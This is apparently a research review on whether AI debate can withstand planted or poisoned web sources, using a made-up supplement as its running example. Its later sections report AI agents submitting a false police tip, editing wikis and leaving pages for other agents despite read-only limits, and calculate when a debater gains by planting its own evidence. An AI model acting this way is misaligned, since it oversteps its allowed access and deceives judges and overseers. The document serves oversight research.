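*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes an experiment in which 4,927 American adults read AI-generated search results on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links made people trust the results more and increased their willingness to share them. Invented or broken links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree, and it was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects, which did not include healthcare or vaccines.

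Citations beyond the first may not add much trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations did no better than one. Some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions, and they trusted those answers less than answers with relevant links. This differs from what Li and Aral found, perhaps because a link to an unrelated subject is easy to spot. A planted page about Belcarin would be on topic, so it may be harder to spot.

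Votes from a public website point to a larger role for the number of citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI answers to their own question. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The association with winning was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and models that search more thoroughly may both cite more pages and write better answers. Still, voters don't seem to have checked the pages.

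Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found much weaker effects. They showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a drug for high blood pressure. Icons showing the answer's sources didn't significantly change how accurate people thought it was. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating the right ones 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. They were more skeptical of the medical answers whatever the screen showed, so a human judge might be warier of claims about Belcarin than of claims about plant care.

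### Whether people open the sources

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that about 95% reported verifying answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people reported always doing so.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking just meant moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, but it isn't clear whether checking made them doubtful or they checked because they already had doubts.

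Page design affects how much people look at sources more than it affects whether they open them. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. When source details were always visible, people moved the mouse over them about 25 times on average, compared with four or five times when they were hidden. But average clicks stayed below one per person in every design, and most people never opened a source. In a much smaller study, Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students clicked on at most about 12% of the references from any chatbot, and they were mostly very satisfied with the answers.

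Human judges in a debate may be more careful than these participants. WebGPT's labelers, for example, spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Unlike the participants in these experiments, a debate judge also hears from an opposing debater, who can open the page and report what it leaves out.

Repetition may be harder for people to guard against. Schuster and colleagues compare their models' behavior to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it even once before. Psychologists have found that the effect can outweigh what people know about the source. So a human judge who reads the same sentence about Belcarin in all three rounds might find it more believable by the end, even if they remember that it came from the company that sells Belcarin.

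## Whether an opposing debater can expose a bad source

Most people who read an AI system's answer never open its sources, and a judge who does open a page about Belcarin may see nothing wrong with it. In a debate, the debater arguing against Belcarin has a reason to look harder, because it gains whenever it shows that a page cited for the supplement is false, copies another page, or comes from someone who profits from the claim. The judge then only has to decide whether the objection is sound, which usually takes less knowledge and time than finding the problem.

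The idea that an opposing debater can expose a bad source applies Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, to sources. Systems without an opponent lack this check. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) proposes a design that uses fewer resources, in which AI agents assess each retrieved document separately. It warns that the agents then have fewer chances to cross-examine conflicting documents, so the system could amplify misinformation from a poisoned corpus.

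A motive isn't enough, however. The opponent also needs something to show the judge, and that depends on which other pages exist.

### When a reliable refutation exists

Suppose a university hospital gave 200 people either Belcarin or a placebo and reported that blood pressure fell by the same amount in both groups. The honest debater, the one assigned the true answer, can quote that result and point out that the maker's page sells the pills and describes only the people who took them. A judge with no medical training can follow this.

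Finding out who is behind a page may take several searches, but AI systems can do it. Jeong and colleagues gave Tool-MAD, their system of two searching agents, a claim about who owns the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*. A search for the newspaper's ownership history found only part of the answer. The agents then rewrote the query to ask how the newspaper's publisher was related to a company called ANSA McAL, and found pages describing the whole chain of ownership.

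The debater for Belcarin can attack the hospital's trial without lying. It can point out that the trial had only 200 people, that the hospital takes money from companies selling blood pressure drugs, or that the maker has changed the recipe since the trial. A careful critic might raise the same points, so the judge can't ignore them. Sources also go out of date. In another Tool-MAD case, a web search found that a police chief had recently died, while the benchmark's official answer dated from before the death. A dishonest debater could also invent a retraction.

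The honest debater still has the stronger position, because it can answer these objections with facts about the trial. For example, if the maker claims that Belcarin lowers blood pressure by 20 points, a trial of 200 people would almost certainly have detected the effect. The dishonest debater has no comparable facts to defend the maker's page.

### When no refutation exists

Now suppose nobody has tested Belcarin, and the only pages about it come from the maker and a dozen review sites. The honest debater can show that the review sites repeat the maker's sentence word for word, that they earn a commission on each sale, and that none of them mentions a trial. This might persuade the judge to give the pages no weight.

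Discrediting the evidence for a claim returns the judge to what they believed before seeing it, because it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If the claim is that a supplement works, a judge who believes that one supplement in ten works should go back to 10% and reject it, but a judge who started at 50% has to guess.

A lack of good evidence counts against Belcarin only if somebody would probably have produced such evidence if it worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that favorable independent trials exist for 60% of supplements that work and 10% of those that don't. A judge who starts at even odds and learns that there is no such trial should lower their confidence that the supplement works to 31% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9)). A data void is more like a case where hardly anyone tests obscure supplements. The two figures might then be 5% and 1%, and the judge should stay at about 49%.

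The debater must also convince the judge that it searched properly, since it is much easier to show a page than to show that no page exists. A complete record of both sides' searches would help. The honest debater might instead cite a health agency's general warning that supplements rarely lower blood pressure, but its opponent can truthfully reply that the warning doesn't mention Belcarin.

Some of the difficulty comes from forcing the judge to pick a winner. Tool-MAD's agents can also answer that there isn't enough information, which is the best answer about a supplement nobody has tested.

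### When both sides have planted pages

A competitor of Belcarin's maker might also plant pages, such as a report of an invented trial in which the supplement failed. The honest debater might want to quote the report because it supports the correct answer. If it does, and the opponent shows that the trial never took place, the judge may decide that the honest debater is lying. An honest debater therefore has to check pages that support its answer as carefully as those that contradict it, and may end up with less to cite than an opponent that quotes anything it finds.

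Accusations also don't help the judge if debaters make them about every source. Suppose half of the cited pages are planted, and each debater says that every page the other cites is planted. The judge then hears the accusation about genuine pages as often as about planted ones.

An accusation is more useful when it comes with proof. Suppose debaters can produce convincing proof, such as a registration record, against 60% of planted pages and, by twisting the facts, against 10% of genuine ones. A judge who starts out thinking a page is equally likely to be planted or genuine should be 86% confident that it is planted after seeing such proof (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1)), but only 31% confident if the accuser offers none (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9)). Debate can therefore expose planted pages only as far as true accusations are easier to document than false ones, and nobody has measured how much easier they are.

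If the two debaters discredit all of each other's pages, the judge is as uncertain as before the debate, just as with an untested supplement. This is better than believing a planted page, but someone who can't make a false claim convincing may still be able to stop a debate from settling the question by planting enough pages that the judge stops trusting any of them.

### Debates over COVID-19 claims

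No published experiment seems to have had debaters argue over a deliberately poisoned web corpus. The closest is Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and were told that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. Both could cite pages from a pool that contained factual sources and misinformation. In a comparison condition, people heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

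Across 448 debate sessions, the human judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debate and 70.1% afterward. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in 448 sessions with a single adviser.

When a single adviser argued unopposed for the wrong answer, people who had begun with the right one gave it up in 51% of 140 sessions. Debate offered some protection, at least to people with mainstream views on COVID-19. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of all their sessions with a single adviser. People with skeptical views did 4.7 points better with debate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

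The researchers collected the pool of pages from Google results, where they found factual pages much more easily than misinformation. The debates therefore resemble the case in which the hospital has tested Belcarin, and we can't tell from them what happens when reliable pages are missing. The main results also don't compare different pools, so we can't tell how accuracy would change if the share of misinformation rose.

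The debaters could do little to investigate a source. They received only expanded extracts of the pages and had no search tool, so they couldn't look up who owned a website. The judges never saw the sources.

Two AI models labeled the methods of persuasion in each debate. Both found that debaters presented conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases but appealed to critical thinking, a category that includes questioning the sources behind a belief, in only 25% to 28%. The debaters apparently relied more on citing other evidence than on exposing bad pages. A debater arguing against Belcarin couldn't cite better evidence if none existed.

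### Debates with no sources

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment in which the debaters had no web search and cited no pages. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each technology.

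The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. The main result is that when one person read a debate and then judged the statement it was about, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. That is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the percentages suggest that only about 90 people took part in that condition. A single adviser made no significant difference.

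The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop wasn't statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it gives the judge missing information than when it has to change an existing belief. The AI judges had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to add. If so, a debate about Belcarin could be quite useful, since no judge knows anything about it beforehand. But the judge would then get nearly all of its information from the debaters, including anything they took from planted pages. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in which debate without hidden information helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognizing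 right answers. Debaters who know only what the maker has published may not be any better at this than the judge.

### Agents that search the web together

Tool-MAD's setup is closer to a debate with web access, but its two agents try to agree on an answer. Neither has to defend a falsehood, so the system doesn't test whether an honest debater can defeat a dishonest one. It does provide evidence about what happens when both sides use the same search tool.

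Jeong and colleagues tested different pairs of agents on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking collections. When one agent searched the web and the other searched Wikipedia, they were right 71% of the time on average. Pairs that both searched the web averaged about 63%, as did pairs that both searched Wikipedia. The researchers think this is because agents with the same tool find overlapping pages and share blind spots.

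The same could happen to opposing debaters. If their search engine doesn't return the hospital's trial, the honest debater will lack its best evidence, however motivated it is to find it. Giving each debater a different search tool might help. Tool-MAD's agents also wrote new queries after reading each other's answers, but this improved accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The margin of error was about six points on each collection, so the real effect could be zero.

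*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which three agents check a claim and then vote. Each has a role, such as critic or scientist, and they share one pool of search results. In one version, the discussion ends if all three agree after the first round. This version generally did worse, which Ning and colleagues attribute mostly to early agreement on a wrong answer that nobody later corrected. Assigning debaters opposite answers prevents this particular failure, because one debater must continue to disagree.

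A third system does assign sides, but only after looking at what it has found. Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, collect ten web articles about a health claim and have an AI model label each one as supporting or refuting it. Each relevant article receives a weight from 0 to 6, with one point for each typical feature of a scientific paper, such as a description of the experiment or a discussion of its limitations. The system then calculates how far the articles agree:

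agreement = (weight of supporting articles − weight of refuting articles) ÷ total weight

The system accepts the claim if the result is 0.7 or higher and rejects it if the result is −0.7 or lower. It holds a debate only when the result falls between these values, and gives one agent supporting articles and the other an equal number of refuting ones.

Adding the debate improved results on two of three collections. The F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, rose from 74.3 to 82.4 for everyday health claims and from 78.3 to 81.4 for consumers' health questions. It fell from 85.5 to 83.1 for claims taken from medical papers. Chen and colleagues ran each method three times and reported the best run, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

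Planted pages could stop this system from holding a debate. Suppose nine blogs, each with a weight of 2, support Belcarin, and one trial report with a weight of 6 refutes it. The agreement is (18 − 6) ÷ 24 = 0.5, so the system holds a debate. If the blogs imitate scientific papers well enough to earn a weight of 6 each, the agreement becomes (54 − 6) ÷ 60 = 0.8. The system then accepts the claim without a debate, so no agent presents the trial.

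### Tests with misleading documents

In a system called MADAM-RAG, AI agents debate what the retrieved documents show, and a final step combines their answers. *Architecture Matters* (2026) rebuilt the system and tested it on a poisoned collection of documents.

The agents noticed conflicts between documents, but the final step couldn't reliably use them to reach correct answers. None of the 14 wrong answers the researchers examined repeated the misleading text's framing, which is encouraging but rests on very few cases. The system appeared to detect more contradictions than any other in the comparison, but the AI model that graded this was right only about 48.5% of the time when it reported a detection. The rebuilt version also differs from the original in ways that may explain some of its failures.

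The researchers suggest giving more weight to answers that match the majority, or adding information about each source's credibility. Following the majority would be risky in the case of Belcarin, since most pages about it may be copies of the maker's.

The agents in MADAM-RAG have no stake in winning, so this experiment is weak evidence of how hard a real opponent would work to expose a planted page. The other results don't show how often an opponent would succeed, or how often a judge would believe a false accusation against a good page. An experiment could measure both by running the same debates with and without planted pages, and having some judges hear only one side.

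### The cost of refuting a page

Even a debater that could expose a bad page may lack the resources to do so. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models write false or misleading articles on subjects such as health and finance, then had an AI agent with web search check them. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average, while checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive writing model to 169 for the cheapest.

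These sums could overwhelm an organization that has to check everything on the web, but a debater needs to check only the pages its opponent cites. At 18 cents each, checking ten pages would cost $1.80. A bigger problem is that this kind of checking can't establish whether some articles are true, however much a debater spends. Huang and colleagues found that models can attribute invented claims to real institutions, and that the agent couldn't verify some of them without consulting experts or seeing unpublished data.

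The institutions in the invented articles were often real, but the people quoted were mostly made up, which makes a quick check misleading. If a planted page quotes a Dr. Harlow of a well-known hospital praising Belcarin, a search will confirm that the hospital exists. The opponent still has to show that no Dr. Harlow works there.

Articles that distort a genuine report can be even harder to attack, because most of their content is true. The checking agent found support for 82.7% of the claims it examined in real articles rewritten with one method. An opponent that checked a few sentences at random would probably find nothing wrong.

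Debates also limit how much each side can write, which makes it matter more that refuting a claim can take more words than asserting it. Each debater in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had three turns of up to 100 words. Suppose it takes 15 words to state that an institute has approved Belcarin, and 60 words to show that the institute doesn't exist. The dishonest debater can name five institutes in 75 words, and its opponent would need all 300 of its words to refute them.

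The opponent's best response is probably to thoroughly disprove one of the five and argue that the judge shouldn't trust the rest. Lawyers use this tactic on witnesses, and it is often reasonable. But a dishonest debater can use it too. If the honest side gets the date of the hospital's trial wrong, the debater for Belcarin can present this small mistake as a reason to ignore the trial.

### What the judge can check

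Suppose the honest debater says that the Belcarin Heart Institute is just a mailbox rented by the maker, and its opponent denies this. A judge who sees only the debate has no way to tell who is right. If the honest debater cites a company register and the opponent cites the institute's description of itself, the judge needs to know that the register is better evidence. The judge can settle a dispute about where a page comes from only by using a source that they already trust or can examine directly. Bloomberg's reporters used old internet address records to connect Russian propaganda sites, and few judges would know how to read such records.

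Letting the judge check a few facts can make things worse. The judge might confirm something true but irrelevant, such as that the maker's page does link to a medical journal, and then trust the maker's side more. Or the judge might ask a fact-checking tool whether it's true that nobody has tested Belcarin. If the tool finds no page that says so, it might mark the honest debater's statement as unsupported. A tool used this way needs to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the evidence doesn't mention.

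A judge's predictable mistakes are especially dangerous because a dishonest debater can plan to exploit them, which it can't do with random ones. For example, a judge who always trusts pages with references gives the debater a reliable way to win. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata showing that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They also cite an experiment in which training AI debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

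*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses detective stories to look for such errors. One debater accuses the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both have the whole story, so neither can gain by finding a better source. The researchers then change how one side argues and test whether the verdict moves towards that side. If the way a debater argues can change the verdict even when both sides have the same reliable evidence, an opponent that exposes every planted page about Belcarin could still lose.

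Voudouris and colleagues propose using several judges with different weaknesses. The benefit depends on how independent the judges' mistakes are. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 87% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Carro and colleagues found that when groups of people voted after a debate, with confident votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When the seven judges were copies of the same model, those in the minority abandoned a right answer after discussion in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models and simulated personalities, they abandoned a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%.

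Mixing models therefore looks more promising than adding copies of one model, though it can't remove a weakness that all the models share. All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested switched to the less reliable source when its statement appeared twice. Because the maker's sentence appears on a dozen sites, a panel of those models might well agree that Belcarin works, even after the opponent has pointed out that the sites all copied it.

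## Debaters that change the web they cite

So far, the debater for Belcarin has had to cite pages that other people wrote. If its tools let it post to the web, it can write the evidence itself. Suppose it is losing because its opponent keeps asking for evidence from a trial. It opens a public wiki's article on supplements, adds a sentence reporting a successful trial of 300 people, and quotes that sentence in the debate. The software that checks quotations finds an exact match because the sentence is now on the page.

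The debater can cite its edit to the wiki article before search engines re-index the page. Search already returns the article, as it did the Reddit threads in the WARP attack, and a tool that opens the live page will show the new sentence immediately.

Wikipedia and most other wikis keep a public record of every edit, so the opponent could show, if it checked, that somebody added the sentence four minutes before the debater quoted it. Ordinary web pages usually have no such record.

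### What training would reward

Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that WebGPT could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference if it had access to web forms. WebGPT learned to browse partly by imitating people, but it could learn to make such edits even if none of those people had made them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes those that lead to a high reward more frequent. The researchers thought this would probably reinforce the edit if the model ever stumbled on it.

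The labelers' instructions emphasized trustworthy references, so the reward favored reliable sites, but it didn't account for who had written the quoted text or when. When WebGPT quoted a page, its software recorded the page's title, the site's domain name and the quoted passage. A second model then scored each answer and its references by predicting how much people would like them. A sentence that WebGPT had added to Wikipedia a minute earlier would look the same in the record as one that had been there for ten years. The same would be true in a debate where the reward is the judge's verdict. If a debater added a sentence for any reason and then won, the reward could reinforce the edit, even if the debater had no plan to deceive anyone.

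Nakano and colleagues nevertheless rated the risk from WebGPT as "very low". The model could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links, and the software ignored any command that wasn't on a short list. They also thought WebGPT was far too weak to find a way around these limits. For more capable models, they wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behavior early. In a debate, a tripwire might be an editable page that the developers control and that an honest debater has no reason to change.

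Many current agents have tools for filling in forms, and some that were only supposed to read the web have apparently found ways to post to it.

### AI agents that write to real websites

In the incidents described here, AI agents wrote to real websites when nobody wanted them to, though none of the incidents involved a debater planting evidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior by its Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It sent the police a tip saying that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description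 near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

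A clearer instruction might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Haiku was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

Anthropic calls most of the reported behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This is worrying for debate because a debater assigned to defend Belcarin can't complete its task as given when no page supports its claim. Anthropic has cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

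In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote Wikipedia articles, including one on scalable oversight, the research field that includes AI debate. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that volunteers accepted some of the agent's changes before flagging one article as probably AI-written. An administrator then blocked the agent for editing without approval. The agent claimed to have chosen its own topics, though Gizmodo notes that its operator may have suggested at least some of its later blog posts about the ban.

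Volunteers flagged the article within days of the agent's arrival, which is encouraging. But TomWikiAssist stated on its user page that it used AI, and a debater planting evidence presumably wouldn't disclose this. The debater might also add one sentence to an existing article, which is harder to notice than an entire new article.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, later found edits that it attributes to OpenAI's agents. It reports that almost all were tests in practice areas and that none appeared on pages visible to general readers (*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026). The foundation is concerned that agents could make large numbers of misleading edits, which volunteers would have to find and undo. A debater's reward doesn't account for that work.

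### When planting a page pays

Whether a debater gains from planting a page depends on what it costs, how likely the debater is to retrieve the page in time, how much the citation helps, and what happens if somebody notices. If retrieval and detection are independent, then:

expected gain = chance of retrieval × (1 − chance of detection) × increase in chance of winning × reward for winning − chance of detection × penalty − cost of planting

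Suppose a win earns a debater 100 points, planting a page subtracts 1 point, and citing that page undetected raises the debater's chance of winning from 40% to 70%. The penalty for getting caught includes everything the debater loses as a result, such as the chance it had of winning honestly. These figures are invented.

| How the debater reaches the page | Chance of retrieval | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected gain |
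|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a search | 20% | 5% | 100 | −0.3 |
| By opening it directly | 100% | 5% | 100 | 22.5 |
| By opening it directly | 100% | 25% | 100 | −3.5 |
| By opening it directly | 100% | 25% | 0 | 21.5 |

For most people who plant pages, the main obstacle is getting them retrieved, but a debater that wrote a page knows its address. If the debater's tool can open any address, planting a page is worthwhile for the debater until the chance of detection reaches about 22%, compared with about 5% if it has to rely on a search.

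The penalty matters just as much. In the last row, a judge who learns that the debater planted the page ignores the citation but imposes no other penalty. The debater then risks almost nothing, so planting a page benefits it unless the chance of detection is above 97%. If a debater caught planting a page lost the whole debate, the deterrent would be much stronger.

How much a planted sentence raises the chance of winning will vary by topic. One about aspirin would appear alongside thousands of genuine studies, so it might add only a percentage point or two. In a data void, it could describe the only trial the judge hears about.

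Developers also have to detect manipulation soon enough. Claude sent the false tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. A debate can be over in minutes, so if the developer finds a planted page two months later, the debater has already received its reward, and many later versions of the model may have been built on that success.

The tip was labeled as spam. Police were unaware of the incident until Anthropic contacted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). A website can therefore reject an agent's text without anyone telling the developer. Rejection makes the text less likely to be retrieved, but the debater is not penalized and can try another site.

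Still, a careful developer of a debate system could probably do better than 72 days. The developer can record everything the debaters do online, and could automatically compare each form they submit with the passages they later quote. Catching a debater that quotes its own post should be much easier than tracing an anonymous website to its owner, if the records are complete and somebody checks them before rewarding the winner.

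### Pages that outlast a debate

A model that has finished training learns nothing from winning a debate, so it will plant a page only if it already tends to do such things. But training involves many debates, so even a very rare action will probably occur in at least one of them. If a debater has a one in 10,000 chance per debate of posting something useful to itself, the chance that it does so at least once in 20,000 debates is about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰).

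A planted page may also remain online for later debates. Suppose a page about Belcarin has a 1% chance of being deleted after each debate on the subject, so that it is available for 100 debates on average. If a search finds it 20% of the time, about 20 debaters will be able to quote it, though only the first had to write it.

The later debaters give up nothing and take hardly any risk. Their records show an ordinary search followed by an accurate quotation, so comparing their posts with their citations would reveal nothing wrong. They may not even be able to tell that an earlier copy of the same model wrote the page they cite.

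If each debate has its own reward, the first debater gains nothing from later wins, so training doesn't directly encourage it to leave pages for others. But every later win reinforces searching for such pages and trusting them. One accidental post could distort the training of many debaters that never posted anything, and an honest debater would lose more often for reasons unrelated to the quality of its arguments.

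Agents have already used pages that other agents left behind. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) describes a study of about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a little-used German wiki. The researchers believe OpenAI was running the agents, which were apparently supposed to read the web but not write to it. Some agents posted answers to questions they had received, and agents that later received the same questions used those answers. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other.

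These agents were cooperating on the same tasks, whereas debaters have opposite aims, which would give them a reason to leave false pages. The researchers saw only what the agents had posted and couldn't tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. If the tasks were tests, no reward would have reinforced the behavior. But training can involve the live web. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review of unintended actions included reinforcement learning environments with internet access.

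Website owners may be unable to delete pages fast enough. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that, at the height of the activity on the German wiki, the agents created roughly 400 pages a day while its administrator deleted around 100. At that rate, the wiki would gain about 1,500 pages in five days. A debater can also choose a site that nobody watches instead of a busy one like Wikipedia, which has far more people watching.

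### Outsiders with a stake in the verdict

Suppose an online marketplace uses AI debates to decide which health claims sellers may make, and approval would earn Belcarin's maker an extra $1 million. Each percentage point added to the chance of approval is then worth $10,000 to the maker. That would pay for writing almost 690,000 articles at the 1.45 cents per article that Huang and colleagues measured, although getting search engines to list them would cost more.

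The maker also has more time than a debater, which has to plant its page during the debate. The maker can spend months building a site, collecting links and waiting for search engines to index it. By the time the debate starts, the page may appear to have a respectable history, so the opponent can't dismiss it as newly created.

However, the maker doesn't choose the debater's queries and can't write a page to answer an objection nobody has raised yet. It can make up for this by publishing many pages. If the debater has an independent 5% chance of finding each page, it has about a 79% chance of finding at least one of 30. The real chance is probably lower, because a search engine that ranks one of the maker's pages low may rank the others low too.

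Penalties for the debater, such as taking away its reward, don't affect Belcarin's maker, and the debater may have quoted the page in good faith. The maker might fear a fine for false advertising, but only if someone can connect the company to the pages. A competitor could use the same methods to get Belcarin rejected, and a government could use them in debates about a war or an election.

For these reasons, outsiders seem to be the more serious threat when a verdict affects money or power. In training, few verdicts matter to anyone outside the lab, so the debaters themselves may be the greater threat.

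### Publishing the questions in advance

The marketplace might have good reasons to announce its debate questions a month early, such as letting researchers submit evidence, but doing so also lets the maker concentrate its effort. A maker with a budget of 500 pages has only half a page for each of 1,000 possible questions, but can use all 500 on a single question if it knows which one will come up.

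A maker with advance notice also knows the question's wording, so the small changes in phrasing that weakened attacks in the experiments by Hu and colleagues are less of a problem. The debaters will still write their own queries, but they will probably start with words from the question.

Researchers at Scale AI report a related problem in *Search time Contamination*. When they tested AI agents that search the web, the agents sometimes retrieved a page containing the test question and its answer, which they could copy instead of working it out. The pages were on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Nobody had to plant them, and the answers were presumably meant to be correct. But someone who knows a debate question could publish it with a false answer, and a search for the question might find that page just as easily.

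Honest people can also use the extra month. A hospital with an unpublished trial of Belcarin, for example, can put the results online. But if nobody has tested the supplement, the maker can invent a trial within a month, while nobody can run a proper one that quickly. Early publication therefore helps the maker most when reliable evidence is missing.

Reusing old questions has much the same effect, since anyone who has read the first debate can prepare for the second. The marketplace could instead publish each question only after the verdict, or restrict the debaters to copies of pages saved before the question was announced.

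## Weighting sources by reliability

A planted page about Belcarin does less damage if the judge knows how far to trust the site that published it. One proposal is to give every source a weight, a number for how much its statements should count. The search tool could use these weights to rank pages, or the judge could see them next to each quotation. A formula could also add up the weights on each side and give the judge the totals.

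### The rule for independent sources

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r. By Bayes' rule, its support for a claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by r ÷ (1 − r), so a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by nine. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which gives each source a weight that a judge can simply add up:

weight = log(r ÷ (1 − r))

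*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the answers makes fewer mistakes. Their proof assumes that the sources err independently, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that r is known for every source.

With natural logarithms, a source with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with a reliability of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. A source at 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and has a weight of zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, because a source that is usually wrong gives a reason to believe the opposite of what it claims.

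Suppose a hospital at 0.9 reports that Belcarin doesn't work, and several review sites at 0.6 claim that it does.

| Review sites for Belcarin | Their total weight | Hospital's weight | Chance that Belcarin works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 14% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.20 | 46% |
| 6 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 56% |
| 12 | 4.87 | 2.20 | 94% |

It takes six review sites to outweigh the hospital's trial. That result is right if all six assessed Belcarin separately, but not if they copied the maker's sentence. The judge should count copies as one source because they have a common origin. The trial's weight of 2.20 then exceeds the group's 0.41 however many copies there are, and the chance that Belcarin works stays at 14%. Without the trial, the whole group would raise a judge's confidence that Belcarin works only from 50% to 60%.

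The judge can easily drop the assumption that both answers are equally likely. If only one supplement in ten works, the judge starts with a total of log(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = −2.20, and one source at 0.9 in favor of Belcarin brings the total to 0, which means even odds.

Weighting a source is harder when r is unknown. A site that has passed five checks out of five appears to have r = 1, which gives it an infinite weight. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which lowers the estimate of r to 6/7 and the weight to 1.79. Berend and Kontorovich also analyze the weight r − 0.5 for sources with very few checks. This weight can never become infinite, but it makes poorer use of a single excellent source. The hospital would have a weight of 0.4 and each review site 0.1, so five copies would be enough to outweigh the hospital, instead of six.

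### Finding the copies

Grouping pages requires knowing which ones share an origin. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which websites list the employers of five researchers. A vote among three independent sites gets four of the five right. When two more sites copy the least accurate one, the vote gets three of the five wrong.

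The main clue that one site has copied another is that they share mistakes, which teachers also look for in multiple-choice tests. Independent sites often agree when both are accurate, but they seldom make the same unusual error.

*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes a method that uses such clues to shrink a suspected copier's vote. It takes the sites one at a time and multiplies each site's vote by the following factor, once for every site before it:

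1 − (chance that the two sites are dependent × chance that a copier copied this item)

If these chances are 90% and 80%, the factor is 0.28. The first site has one vote, the second 0.28 and the third about 0.08. A thousand copies add up to less than 1.4 votes. For sites at 0.6, that gives a total weight of about 0.56, so they could never outweigh the hospital.

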